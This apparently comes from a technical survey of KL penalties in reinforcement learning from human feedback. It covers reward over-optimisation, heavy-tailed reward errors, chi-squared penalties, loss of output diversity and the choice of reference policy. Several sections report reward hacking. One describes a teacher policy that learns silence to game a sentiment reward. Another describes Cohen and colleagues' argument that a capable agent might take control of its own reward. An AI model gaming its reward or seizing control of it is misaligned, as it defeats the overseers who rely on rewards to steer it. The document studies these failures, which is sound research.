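The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. The factor exp((value + error)/β) then splits into a product, and the error's part cancels when we calculate the distribution of true value under the Gibbs policy. Provided the exponential averages are finite, this distribution is exactly what an error-free reward would give at the same β. The error still reduces the gain at a given divergence, because part of the divergence comes from favouring responses with high error. If the value and the error are normal with equal variances, the policy gets 71 per cent of the gain that a perfect reward would allow at the same divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value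 has no upper limit, its average under the policy grows without limit as β falls.

In that case there is no over-optimisation to prevent, and a weaker penalty is always better. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore have another cause, which Kwa and colleagues think is dependence between error and true value. Their example has a standard normal true value and an error with standard deviation 2, but only for responses worth between −1 and 1. The proxy is correct on average at every level of true value. But almost all of the very highest scores belong to responses in that band, so selecting for ever higher scores pushes the average true value towards 1 instead of letting it grow. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but better responses within the band still have an advantage, and it decides the outcome at very high scores.)

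Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. On 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. On random sequences of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. They also searched for the sequences that the larger model would score highest. A policy that produced the best one 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama, because Llama would almost never produce that sequence, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

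This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but Kwa and colleagues admit several limits. They could search only a tiny part of the space of texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors without proving it. Their positive theorem assumes independence, which probably fails in practice. A model with a limited context has finitely many inputs, so its rewards cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The theorem about heavy tails therefore applies only when the rewards the model can reach are large enough to behave as if they were heavy-tailed. Policies that exploit a heavy tail with almost no divergence are also only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may not find them.

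### Staying close to an imitator

The penalty also relies on the reference policy being safe to stay close to. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a language model only approximates the people whose text it imitates, so a policy can be close to the model without being close to the people.

An imitator trained on a careful person may give a probability of 1 per cent to an action that the person would never choose. If it otherwise matches the person, KL(person‖imitator) is only −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite because the policy sometimes does what the person never does. Training the imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small and the penalty makes KL(policy‖imitator) small, but together they do not bound KL(policy‖person).

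In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator has good reason to give such actions some probability, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify whichever of them score well. A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make the policy always take an action that the imitator would take about once in 22,000 tries.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One such explanation is "behave like the person until some event happens for the first time, and then maximise reward". If this takes Δ more bits to write than the ordinary explanation, it starts with at least 2^−Δ times as much weight. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until the event happens, so no data from before then can distinguish them. After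 the event, the KL divergence between a policy that gets nearly the maximum reward and the imitator is at most Δ log 2, or about 69 nats if Δ is 100. This bound covers the rest of the agent's life and doesn't depend on how safely the person behaved.

More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has never happened before becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The argument matters most if near-maximal reward is a bad outcome, which Cohen and colleagues expect for a very capable agent that could take control of its own reward.

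They tested part of the argument with the open language model Mixtral-8x7B, which served as the reference policy and also played a student talking to a teacher. The policy being trained played the teacher, and its reward was how positive another model rated the student's replies. An ordinary penalty was hard to tune because it was either so strong that the teacher learned nothing or too weak to matter once the teacher had found a high-scoring strategy. They therefore built a network whose total KL over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit.

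With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because after those the reference also assigns a high probability to silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the reference's conversations better in 89 per cent of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher and 85 per cent with the 10-nat one.

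With the same total budget of 20 nats, the teacher gave a larger share of empty replies in longer conversations, even though its divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence of a response or conversation rather than the average per token. They also doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations Mixtral was trained on has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the policy is probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. The experiment is small, with three or four runs per budget, and it doesn't test the general claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple.

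The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the person. Nobody knows how to compute or closely approximate such an imitator for a language model.

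### Capping the reward

If heavy tails are the problem, bounding the reward is the obvious fix. The log-partition function is then finite at every β, and the gain in proxy reward goes to zero as the KL divergence does. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

The cap has to apply to each response's reward. Capping the expected reward instead makes things worse, because it limits how much the policy can gain. Under heavy-tailed error, the policy can achieve almost all of that gain with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, so its true value stays close to the reference's.

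A cap can also remove important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, where large gains and losses are real and clipping the rewards would remove the agent's incentive to account for them. A cap also doesn't address ordinary over-optimisation. In the opening example, the gold reward falls to 0.05 even though the rewards lie between 0 and 2.

### A penalty on the ratio instead of its logarithm

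KL averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, so it grows slowly as a policy favours rare responses. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[π/π_ref] − 1.

A policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives one time in a million has a KL divergence from the reference of 13.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 999,999.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for chi-squared because it measures how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y, and suppose that its root-mean-square size under the reference is ε. Then, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

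E_π[|e|] = E_ref[(π/π_ref)|e|] ≤ ε √(1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)).

Suppose that the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by 100 and is otherwise exact, so that ε = 0.1. A policy that gives this response 1 per cent of the time has an average error of 1. Its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, which gives little indication of the error, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100, and the bound is 1.005.

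This fits the adversarial interpretation of the penalty. The KL penalty guards against errors whose exponential average under the reference is limited, but fitting a reward model doesn't guarantee such a limit. Fitting does control the mean squared error on responses like the training data, which the chi-squared bound depends on.

Huang and colleagues use a penalty of β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. If rewards have a range of R, the best policy then makes no response more than 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference does, whereas the limit under KL alone is exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and about 22,000. The method changes DPO only slightly, replacing log(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and capping the difference in this term between the two responses.

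In one of their examples, the reference policy gives a plain answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two rare answers are worth 1 and 0, and all other answers are worth 0. If each rare answer has probability 0.005, there is about a 13 per cent chance that neither appears in 100 comparisons. The data then gives no basis for telling them apart, and the reward model may swap their scores, giving 1 to the worthless answer and 0 to the good one. The table shows how the best policy for those wrong scores behaves.

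| Penalty | β | Plain answer | Overrated answer | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| KL | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| KL | 0.22 (best) | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Chi-squared and KL | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared and KL | 0.07 (best) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

With β = 0.1, the KL policy performs worse than the reference. A larger β recovers most of the lost performance in this example, but Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which no value of β works well for DPO.

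They also prove that, with n comparisons and a suitable β, the learned policy falls short of any chosen policy π′ by at most a constant times √((1 + χ²(π′‖π_ref))/n). This bound depends on how well the data cover π′, not every other policy that training might have reached. It assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the network can represent the best policy. The constant contains exp(2R), where R is the reward range, and this factor is about 160,000 when R = 6. In practice, the bound is therefore more useful as a reason for choosing the penalty than as a prediction of performance.

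Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach chi-squared by another route. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation c under the reference policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference. The proxy is then c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. No policy can raise the average of that remainder by more than √χ², so

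gain in true reward ≥ ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − c²) χ²) ) / c.

If the correlation c is 0.8, the true reward is certain to improve whenever the proxy gain exceeds 0.6√χ². A developer who has an estimate of c can check this condition after training. When each choice also affects later states, the χ² divergence has to be between *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there.

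Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in RLHF and in simulations of insulin dosing, pandemic policy and traffic. In RLHF, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for each penalty at its best coefficient. The insulin and traffic figures are in thousands.

| Task | No penalty | Reference | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
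|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
| Insulin | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |

In every task, training without a penalty failed badly, and a well-chosen penalty of either kind prevented this. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' early-stopping result, since an unpenalised run might also have done well if stopped in time.

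The advantage of chi-squared over KL is small. In RLHF it is 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between runs with the KL penalty, although the chi-squared runs were more consistent and worked well over a wider range of coefficients. In the insulin and pandemic tasks, the choice between penalising actions and penalising occupancy matters more than the choice of divergence. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in the actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty reflects the full change in glucose. For a language model that writes a single response, the action and occupancy penalties are equivalent, so the benefit of penalising occupancy would appear only in longer tasks, such as conversations or tool use.

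### Pessimistic reward estimates

Another approach is to lower each response's estimated reward before optimisation, according to how uncertain the estimate is. The policy will then favour a response that nobody has judged only if its original estimate is very high.

According to Huang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that when rewards are a linear function of known features, a policy trained on the plain estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover a good policy. Pessimism is difficult to apply to language models because the uncertainty is hard to measure. Several groups have tried to build it into DPO by adding a term that rewards imitation of the reference policy's responses, but Huang and colleagues prove that this can fail for realistic model classes, and it fails on their example with the two rare answers.

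A more common approximation is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude, in the title of a 2023 paper cited by Aouad and colleagues, that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Cohen and colleagues see ensembles as a possible step towards their cautious imitator, but where an error could be catastrophic, they are reluctant to endorse them without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

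## Does the penalty preserve the variety of a model's outputs?

Training on checkable answers often makes a model more accurate on its first try but less likely than before to succeed at least once in many tries. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to write database queries on the Bird benchmark. With GRPO and no KL penalty, single-try accuracy on Bird rose from 42.4 to 58.5 per cent, while pass@16 fell from 75.0 to 67.7 per cent. On Spider, a similar benchmark that the model had not trained on, single-try accuracy rose by 2 points and pass@16 fell from 93.2 to 80.6 per cent.

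A KL penalty should help preserve variety, because it penalises departures from a varied reference policy. Researchers disagree about how much it helps and why it often fails.

### Positive probability is a weak guarantee

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the Gibbs policy and correctly points out that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the optimal policy. It concludes that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution", but some of those probabilities can still be far too small to matter.

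*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that, at commonly used settings, the optimal policy is itself concentrated on a few outputs. Its main tool is the ratio rule, which gives the log-odds between two responses under the optimal policy by adding their reward difference, divided by β, to their log-odds under the reference policy. The table applies this rule to two pairs of responses and gives the probability of the second response in each pair, ignoring all other responses.

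| Pair of responses | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely under the reference, rewards 1.0 and 0.9 | 27% | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Reference odds of 15 to 1, both rewards 1 | 6.25% | 6.25% |

In the first pair, a reward gap of 0.1 gives odds of e, or about 2.7, to 1 in favour of the higher-reward response at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001 the odds are e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, to 1, so in practice sampling would almost certainly never produce the lower-reward response.

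The two answers in the second pair have equal rewards, as any two correct answers do under a right-or-wrong checker, so weakening the penalty does not make the rarer answer more likely relative to the common one.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, the two responses are equally likely at exactly one value of β:

β = ( r(b) − r(a) ) / ( log π_ref(a) − log π_ref(b) ).

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a familiar response had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and a rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives β ≈ 0.13 as the value at which the two are equally likely, and the trained policy switched from favouring the familiar response to favouring the rarer one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. This value depends on the pair of responses, so in general no single β makes all the good responses equally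 likely.

This explains why correct answers stay unevenly distributed, but not why pass@k falls below its starting value. With right-or-wrong rewards, the Gibbs policy gives every correct response a higher probability than the reference does, so it is more likely to solve each training problem in any given number of tries. If the reference solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, its pass@16 on that problem is 15 per cent. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy would solve it 99.6 per cent of the time on a single try. The fall must therefore come from a network that can't represent the Gibbs policy, training that doesn't find it, or poor generalisation from training problems to test problems.

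### When the network can't represent the target

Dymetman argues that the network's limits matter more as β falls, because a small advantage in success rate then outweighs a large difference in divergence. A language model can easily memorise one correct answer, but reproducing the reference's whole mix of correct answers is much harder because the probabilities at every branching point have to fit together. At small β, a policy that has memorised a few answers can therefore score higher on the objective than a varied policy that is occasionally wrong.

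Dymetman's toy experiment uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 sequences correct. The reference policy produces a correct sequence about 35 per cent of the time. In the policy being trained, the last token can depend on the middle one but not on the first, so it can't represent the reference's full mix of correct sequences. The problem is small enough to compute the objective and its gradient exactly.

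| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model, which is the reference restricted to correct sequences, has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. It assigns roughly 49 per cent of its probability to the six correct sequences that don't repeat a single token, and the trained policy almost never produces these. Eight randomly generated references showed the same pattern.

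Some of this loss is unavoidable. To be right every time, a policy of this restricted form can use at most three sequences, one for each middle token. The policy of this form closest to the filtered model in forward KL is much more varied, but it is right only 39 per cent of the time, barely more often than the reference.

The policy didn't have to take the final step from three sequences to one. It could give 000, 111 and 222 in the reference's proportions and still always be right. At every β this scores higher on the objective than giving only 000, because the reward is the same and the divergence is smaller, but gradient ascent didn't reach it. Dymetman reports a related failure with an unrestricted policy, which could represent the filtered model exactly. That policy also collapsed at small β when training started from the reference, but much less when training started from the solution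 for a larger β. So the toy experiment is evidence about training as well as about what the network can represent.

### Collapse along the way

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the way that training moves the policy. They consider a policy with one adjustable score per outcome, where the probability of an outcome is proportional to the exponential of its score. If training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, the log-odds of outcome i against outcome j change at the rate

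p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. The probabilities appear because the policy learns most from what it already does most. Of two equally good outcomes, the more common one therefore pulls ahead.

To see how strong the effect is, suppose that two correct outcomes start with probabilities of 30 and 20 per cent and a wrong one with 50 per cent. Solving the equations gives these odds between the correct outcomes.

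| Success rate | Odds, gradient of expected reward | Odds, Gibbs policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 99.9% | 12.8 | 1.5 |

The policy here gradually stops producing a correct outcome, even without sampling noise or a difference in reward. Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence as exponential, which overstates it when rewards are equal, because the advantages shrink as errors become rare.

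They also call collapse inevitable under expected reward, and treat a KL penalty as only opposing it and needing careful tuning. But with exact gradients, the pull towards common responses stops at the Gibbs policy, because the penalised reward there is the same for every response. A toy problem in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) is consistent with this. It had 100 actions in four blocks, two of them rewarded, and GRPO kept both rewarded blocks for any β above zero.

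Language models can lose variety even when trained with a KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either. At values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model favoured. According to their theory, the optimal policy would keep the original odds between the two numbers, so a run that settled on 2 had moved away from the optimum. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the optimum causes the collapse.

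### Why "mode-seeking" is a poor guide

Many papers explain collapse by saying that minimising reverse KL favours one mode, or peak, while minimising forward KL covers them all. This idea comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If we fit a single bell curve to a target with two well-separated peaks, minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretches it across both.

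Maximising the KL-regularised objective minimises the reverse KL from the policy to the Gibbs policy, not to the reference. If the policy is flexible enough to match the Gibbs policy, minimising the KL in either direction gives the same result, however many peaks the Gibbs policy has.

Using the forward KL as the penalty also changes the target. The best policy becomes β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), as an earlier section described. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of this objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL from any fixed target.

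Under the new formula, the pair with equal rewards keeps its odds of 15 to 1. In the pair with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the second response has a probability of 29 per cent at β = 0.1 and 0.5 per cent at β = 0.001. Under reverse KL, the figures are 27 per cent and practically zero. When β is small, a forward penalty therefore leaves much more probability on slightly worse responses, but it also leaves more on wrong ones.

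The old intuition still applies when the network can't match its target, as in Dymetman's experiment. Dymetman suggests minimising the forward KL from the filtered model to the policy, which favours policies that cover all the correct answers. This differs from adding a forward KL penalty to expected reward, and it requires samples from the filtered model or a good approximation to it.

### Changing the reward

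If the target is the problem, the direct remedy is to choose a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks a reward threshold τ and an anchor z, the response above the threshold that the reference finds most likely. Every response y that reaches the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ),

and the others keep their original reward. Substituting this into the Gibbs formula cancels π_ref(y), so all the responses above the threshold become equally likely. For the pair with odds of 15 to 1, the rarer answer needs a bonus of only 0.27 at β = 0.1, or 0.0027 at β = 0.001. In training, the anchor comes from the current batch.

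When the task was to choose 1 or 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers almost equally often and kept the correct format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer open-ended questions. They compared MARA with RLOO, a standard method that scores each response against the others in its group.

| Method | Training reward | Reward from a different model | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
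|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward version produced the most distinct answers, though the standard errors for that measure are about 0.25. Semantic diversity (how far apart the answers are in meaning) stayed below its starting value. In a drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 high-scoring molecules on average, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, an established method. These gains are modest and come from changing a few lines of code.

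MARA's target is awkward for long text because, among responses above the threshold, the bonus cancels the part of the penalty that favours text likely under the reference policy, leaving only an entropy bonus. If only the final number is checked, a clear solution and a page of nonsense ending in the right number have equal target probability, and there are far more ways to write nonsense. Training is unlikely to reach this target because it starts from a coherent model, but the objective no longer prevents nonsense.

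Sinha and colleagues instead divide each outcome's reward by its current probability. This *inverse probability scaling* cancels the factor p that favours common outcomes. Without a KL penalty, the policy stops changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. If there are only two outcomes, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, they get probabilities of 53 and 47 per cent. However, a large number of mediocre outcomes can take most of the probability away from the good ones. A thousand outcomes with a reward of 0.1 each would together get ten times as much probability as ten outcomes with a reward of 1 each.

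Their version of GRPO estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency among the responses to the same prompt, and sets a floor on that estimate so that rare outcomes don't get enormous rewards. They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several hypotheses fit the same evidence, and measured the share of valid hypotheses that the trained model produced. Every method included a KL penalty.

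| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 44% | 90% | 61% |

The differences are large and averaged over five runs, but the tasks suit the method because answers repeat and are easy to count. If all the responses in a group are different, they have the same estimated frequency, so the scaling multiplies every reward by the same number, and GRPO's normalisation removes that factor. Applying the method to essays or proofs would require a rule for when two of them count as the same outcome.

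The molecule results are harder to trust. On a task called All-Amide, with a budget of 5,000 evaluations, Sinha and colleagues report 1,478 high-scoring molecules for their method and an average of 1 for REINVENT. In GX-Chen and colleagues' runs on a task of the same name, REINVENT needed only 1,427 evaluations to find its first 100. The gap in Sinha and colleagues' results is probably due more to a badly performing baseline than to the new method.

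### Training on the reference's own correct answers

Li and colleagues keep the reward and change the divergence. Before training, they sample eight answers to each problem from the reference policy. For a Llama model, a problem counts as nearly solved if at least six of the eight answers are correct. On these problems, the loss contains only a divergence, either the forward KL or the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which averages each policy's KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two. On the remaining problems, the model trains on reward with no penalty. The table gives results for the model trained on Bird, including its average pass@k on six sets of mathematics problems, with k between 8 and 64.

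| Method | Bird, single try | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The new methods preserve much more of the model's ability on other tasks. On Bird, forward KL is no better than reverse KL at pass@16, and every method scores below the starting model. Applying both the Jensen–Shannon term and the reward to all problems raised pass@16 to 76.6 on Bird and 90.3 on Spider, but single-try accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4, below plain GRPO.

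The forward KL runs also removed the penalty from hard problems and the reward from easy ones, so these results don't isolate the effect of the divergence. The stored answers are all correct answers from the reference policy, so the forward KL term amounts to supervised training on them. This is close to the forward KL from the filtered model that Dymetman recommends, at least on the easy problems.

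Li and colleagues say that reverse KL speeds up the loss of variety, whereas Sinha and colleagues say that a penalty opposes it. Experiments comparing reverse KL with no penalty do not settle the disagreement, because reverse KL preserved more pass@16 on Bird but did worse on mathematics. Training does not always lower pass@k. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, average pass@k rose from 65.4 to about 68 with GRPO, with or without reverse KL, and to over 70 with their own methods.

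Another of their experiments conflicts with GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation. They built a model that answers database questions in five styles and sampled it 32 times per question. Training with reverse KL left most answers in one style, while training with forward KL preserved several. If the styles are equally correct, the best policy under either penalty keeps them in their original proportions. In that case, the loss of variety under reverse KL must have come from the training process rather than from the policy it was aiming for.

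*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both directions of KL in the same runs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a penalty until its accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked. They then continued training from that checkpoint, using it as the reference, with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. Up to β = 0.1, the penalty only delayed a decline in accuracy. At β = 1, it stopped the decline but also any further progress. After 100 further steps, the reverse KL was much lower in runs with a larger β, but the forward KL fell much more slowly as β increased. The policy was keeping to outputs the reference might produce, but dropping some that the reference usually produced.

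Their remedy adds a correct answer from the reference to every group of responses. It also computes the policy update for a mixture of the policy and the reference, which allows larger changes to tokens to which the reference assigns high probability. This requires about 25 per cent more text generation. Across three sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 40.6 to 45.8 per cent and pass@16 from 60.5 to 62.3 per cent. Both gains are relative to the peak checkpoint, so they don't show whether the method recovers variety lost before that point.

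Huang, Wu and colleagues attribute the penalty's failure to the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL. But their main runs put k3 in the loss, which in effect penalises the forward KL at each token. Runs with k2, which penalises the reverse KL, declined in the same way, so the direction of the penalty at each token seems to matter little here. Both versions apply the penalty only to text that the current policy generates, so neither gives much signal about solutions that the policy has stopped producing. Both ARMOR and Li and colleagues add the reference policy's correct answers to the training data, which trains the model on such solutions again.

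## Which reference policy should be used, and can it be moved or dropped?

The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β), so replacing π_ref with another policy π_new has the same effect as keeping π_ref and adding β log(π_new/π_ref) to the reward. At β = 0.1, making a response ten times as likely under the reference has the same effect as adding 0.23 to its reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) applies this relationship to a reward equal to β times the log ratio between a target distribution and the reference, for which the best policy is the target itself.

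### What each choice assumes

A uniform reference encodes no knowledge of which actions are good. This is reasonable for a robot or a simple game, but it suits text poorly, as noted earlier. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two widely used algorithms, soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic, among the methods that use a uniform reference.

Using a pretrained model as the reference policy assumes that text resembling its training data is a sensible default. This suited Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, which asked for continuations of a passage. It suits an assistant less well, because a pretrained model may continue a question instead of answering it, and the penalty then discourages answering. Using a fine-tuned model, as Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team did, assumes that the example answers it was trained on show roughly the right behaviour.

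The remaining option is to use the policy from before the latest update as the reference. This assumes little about which behaviour is good but relies heavily on the reward, because nothing keeps the policy near its starting point.

Fine-tuning can make a reference too narrow. Standard fine-tuning pushes the probability of each token in the example answer towards 1 and the probabilities of all other tokens towards 0, and the KL penalty then heavily penalises the policy for choosing those other tokens. *GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a constant to the example token's log-probability under the base model, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the base model gives that token 20 per cent and the constant is 3, the new target is 83 per cent, and the other tokens keep their relative proportions.

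After reinforcement learning, a Qwen2.5-7B model prepared in this way averaged 59.6 per cent on six mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 55.1 per cent after standard fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was both the starting point and the reference policy, so the gain could come from either role.

### How rare is too rare?

Suppose the reference gives a response with probability q, and its reward is higher than every other response's by d. If the others all tie, the best policy gives this response half the time when

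d/β = log( (1 − q)/q ).

The last two columns of the table show the best policy's probability for the response when the reward gap is 1.

| Probability under the reference | d/β needed for 50% | Best policy at β = 0.1 | Best policy at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 0.002% | 33% |

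In theory, a small enough β therefore makes almost any response common. Achieving this in training is harder, because the policy has to produce a response before the reward can reinforce it. With 16 samples per prompt, a one-in-a-million answer appears about once in 60,000 batches.

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* describes a 2025 theorem by Foster and colleagues that makes this precise. Let C be the largest ratio π*/π_ref for any response, and let rewards lie between 0 and R. In the worst case, finding a nearly optimal policy takes a number of samples of at least the order of

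min{ C, exp(R/β) }.

C cannot exceed exp(R/β) for rewards in this range, so C determines how hard it is to find a good answer. For the one-in-a-million answer at β = 0.05, C is about a million. Lowering β further does not make the answer easier to find, but using a reference policy that gives it one time in a hundred cuts C to about 100.

### A moving reference limits each update

Many algorithms measure divergence from the latest policy, so that one noisy batch of data cannot change the policy too much. *On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent* (2025) separates this *drift* penalty from a penalty that belongs to the objective. With KL divergence for both, update k chooses the policy π that maximises

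E_π[Q_k] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − λ KL(π‖π_k),

where π_k is the latest policy, Q_k gives the value of each action under it, and λ sets the price of moving. Mirror descent is a relative of gradient descent. Each step improves a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for distance moved, with KL divergence here in place of the usual squared distance.

Other algorithms limit the divergence instead of penalising it. Relative entropy policy search (REPS), which Jan Peters and colleagues introduced in 2010, limits how far the new distribution over states and actions can diverge from the old one. The solution reweights the old distribution exponentially, and the limit's Lagrange multiplier takes the place of β. TRPO limits the KL divergence between successive policies, averaged over states that the old policy visits.

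Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO), limited the KL divergence instead of penalising it, because rewards and KL divergence have no common scale, which makes a penalty coefficient hard to set. MPO first reweights sampled actions by the exponential of their estimated value, then trains the network to imitate the result, with a second limit on how far the network can move. The new policy comes first in MPO's KL divergence and second in TRPO's, but the difference hardly matters for small updates. MPO estimates the values as if the current policy will make all later choices. The same shortcut failed in the earlier two-token example, but MPO's reference moves, so later updates can correct the error.

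PPO's usual form has no KL term between successive policies. For a sampled token with advantage A and probability ratio w = π/π_old, PPO maximises

min{ wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A }.

Setting ε = 0.2 gives the 20 per cent limit described earlier. If a token with a positive advantage overshoots the limit, its gradient is zero and nothing pulls it back. The same ratio can produce very different divergences. Raising a token from 50 to 60 per cent produces a divergence of about 0.02 nats, while raising one from 1 to 1.2 per cent produces about 0.0002. Clipping therefore restricts rare tokens much more than a KL limit would, and some developers now set the upper limit higher than the lower one so that rare tokens can grow faster.

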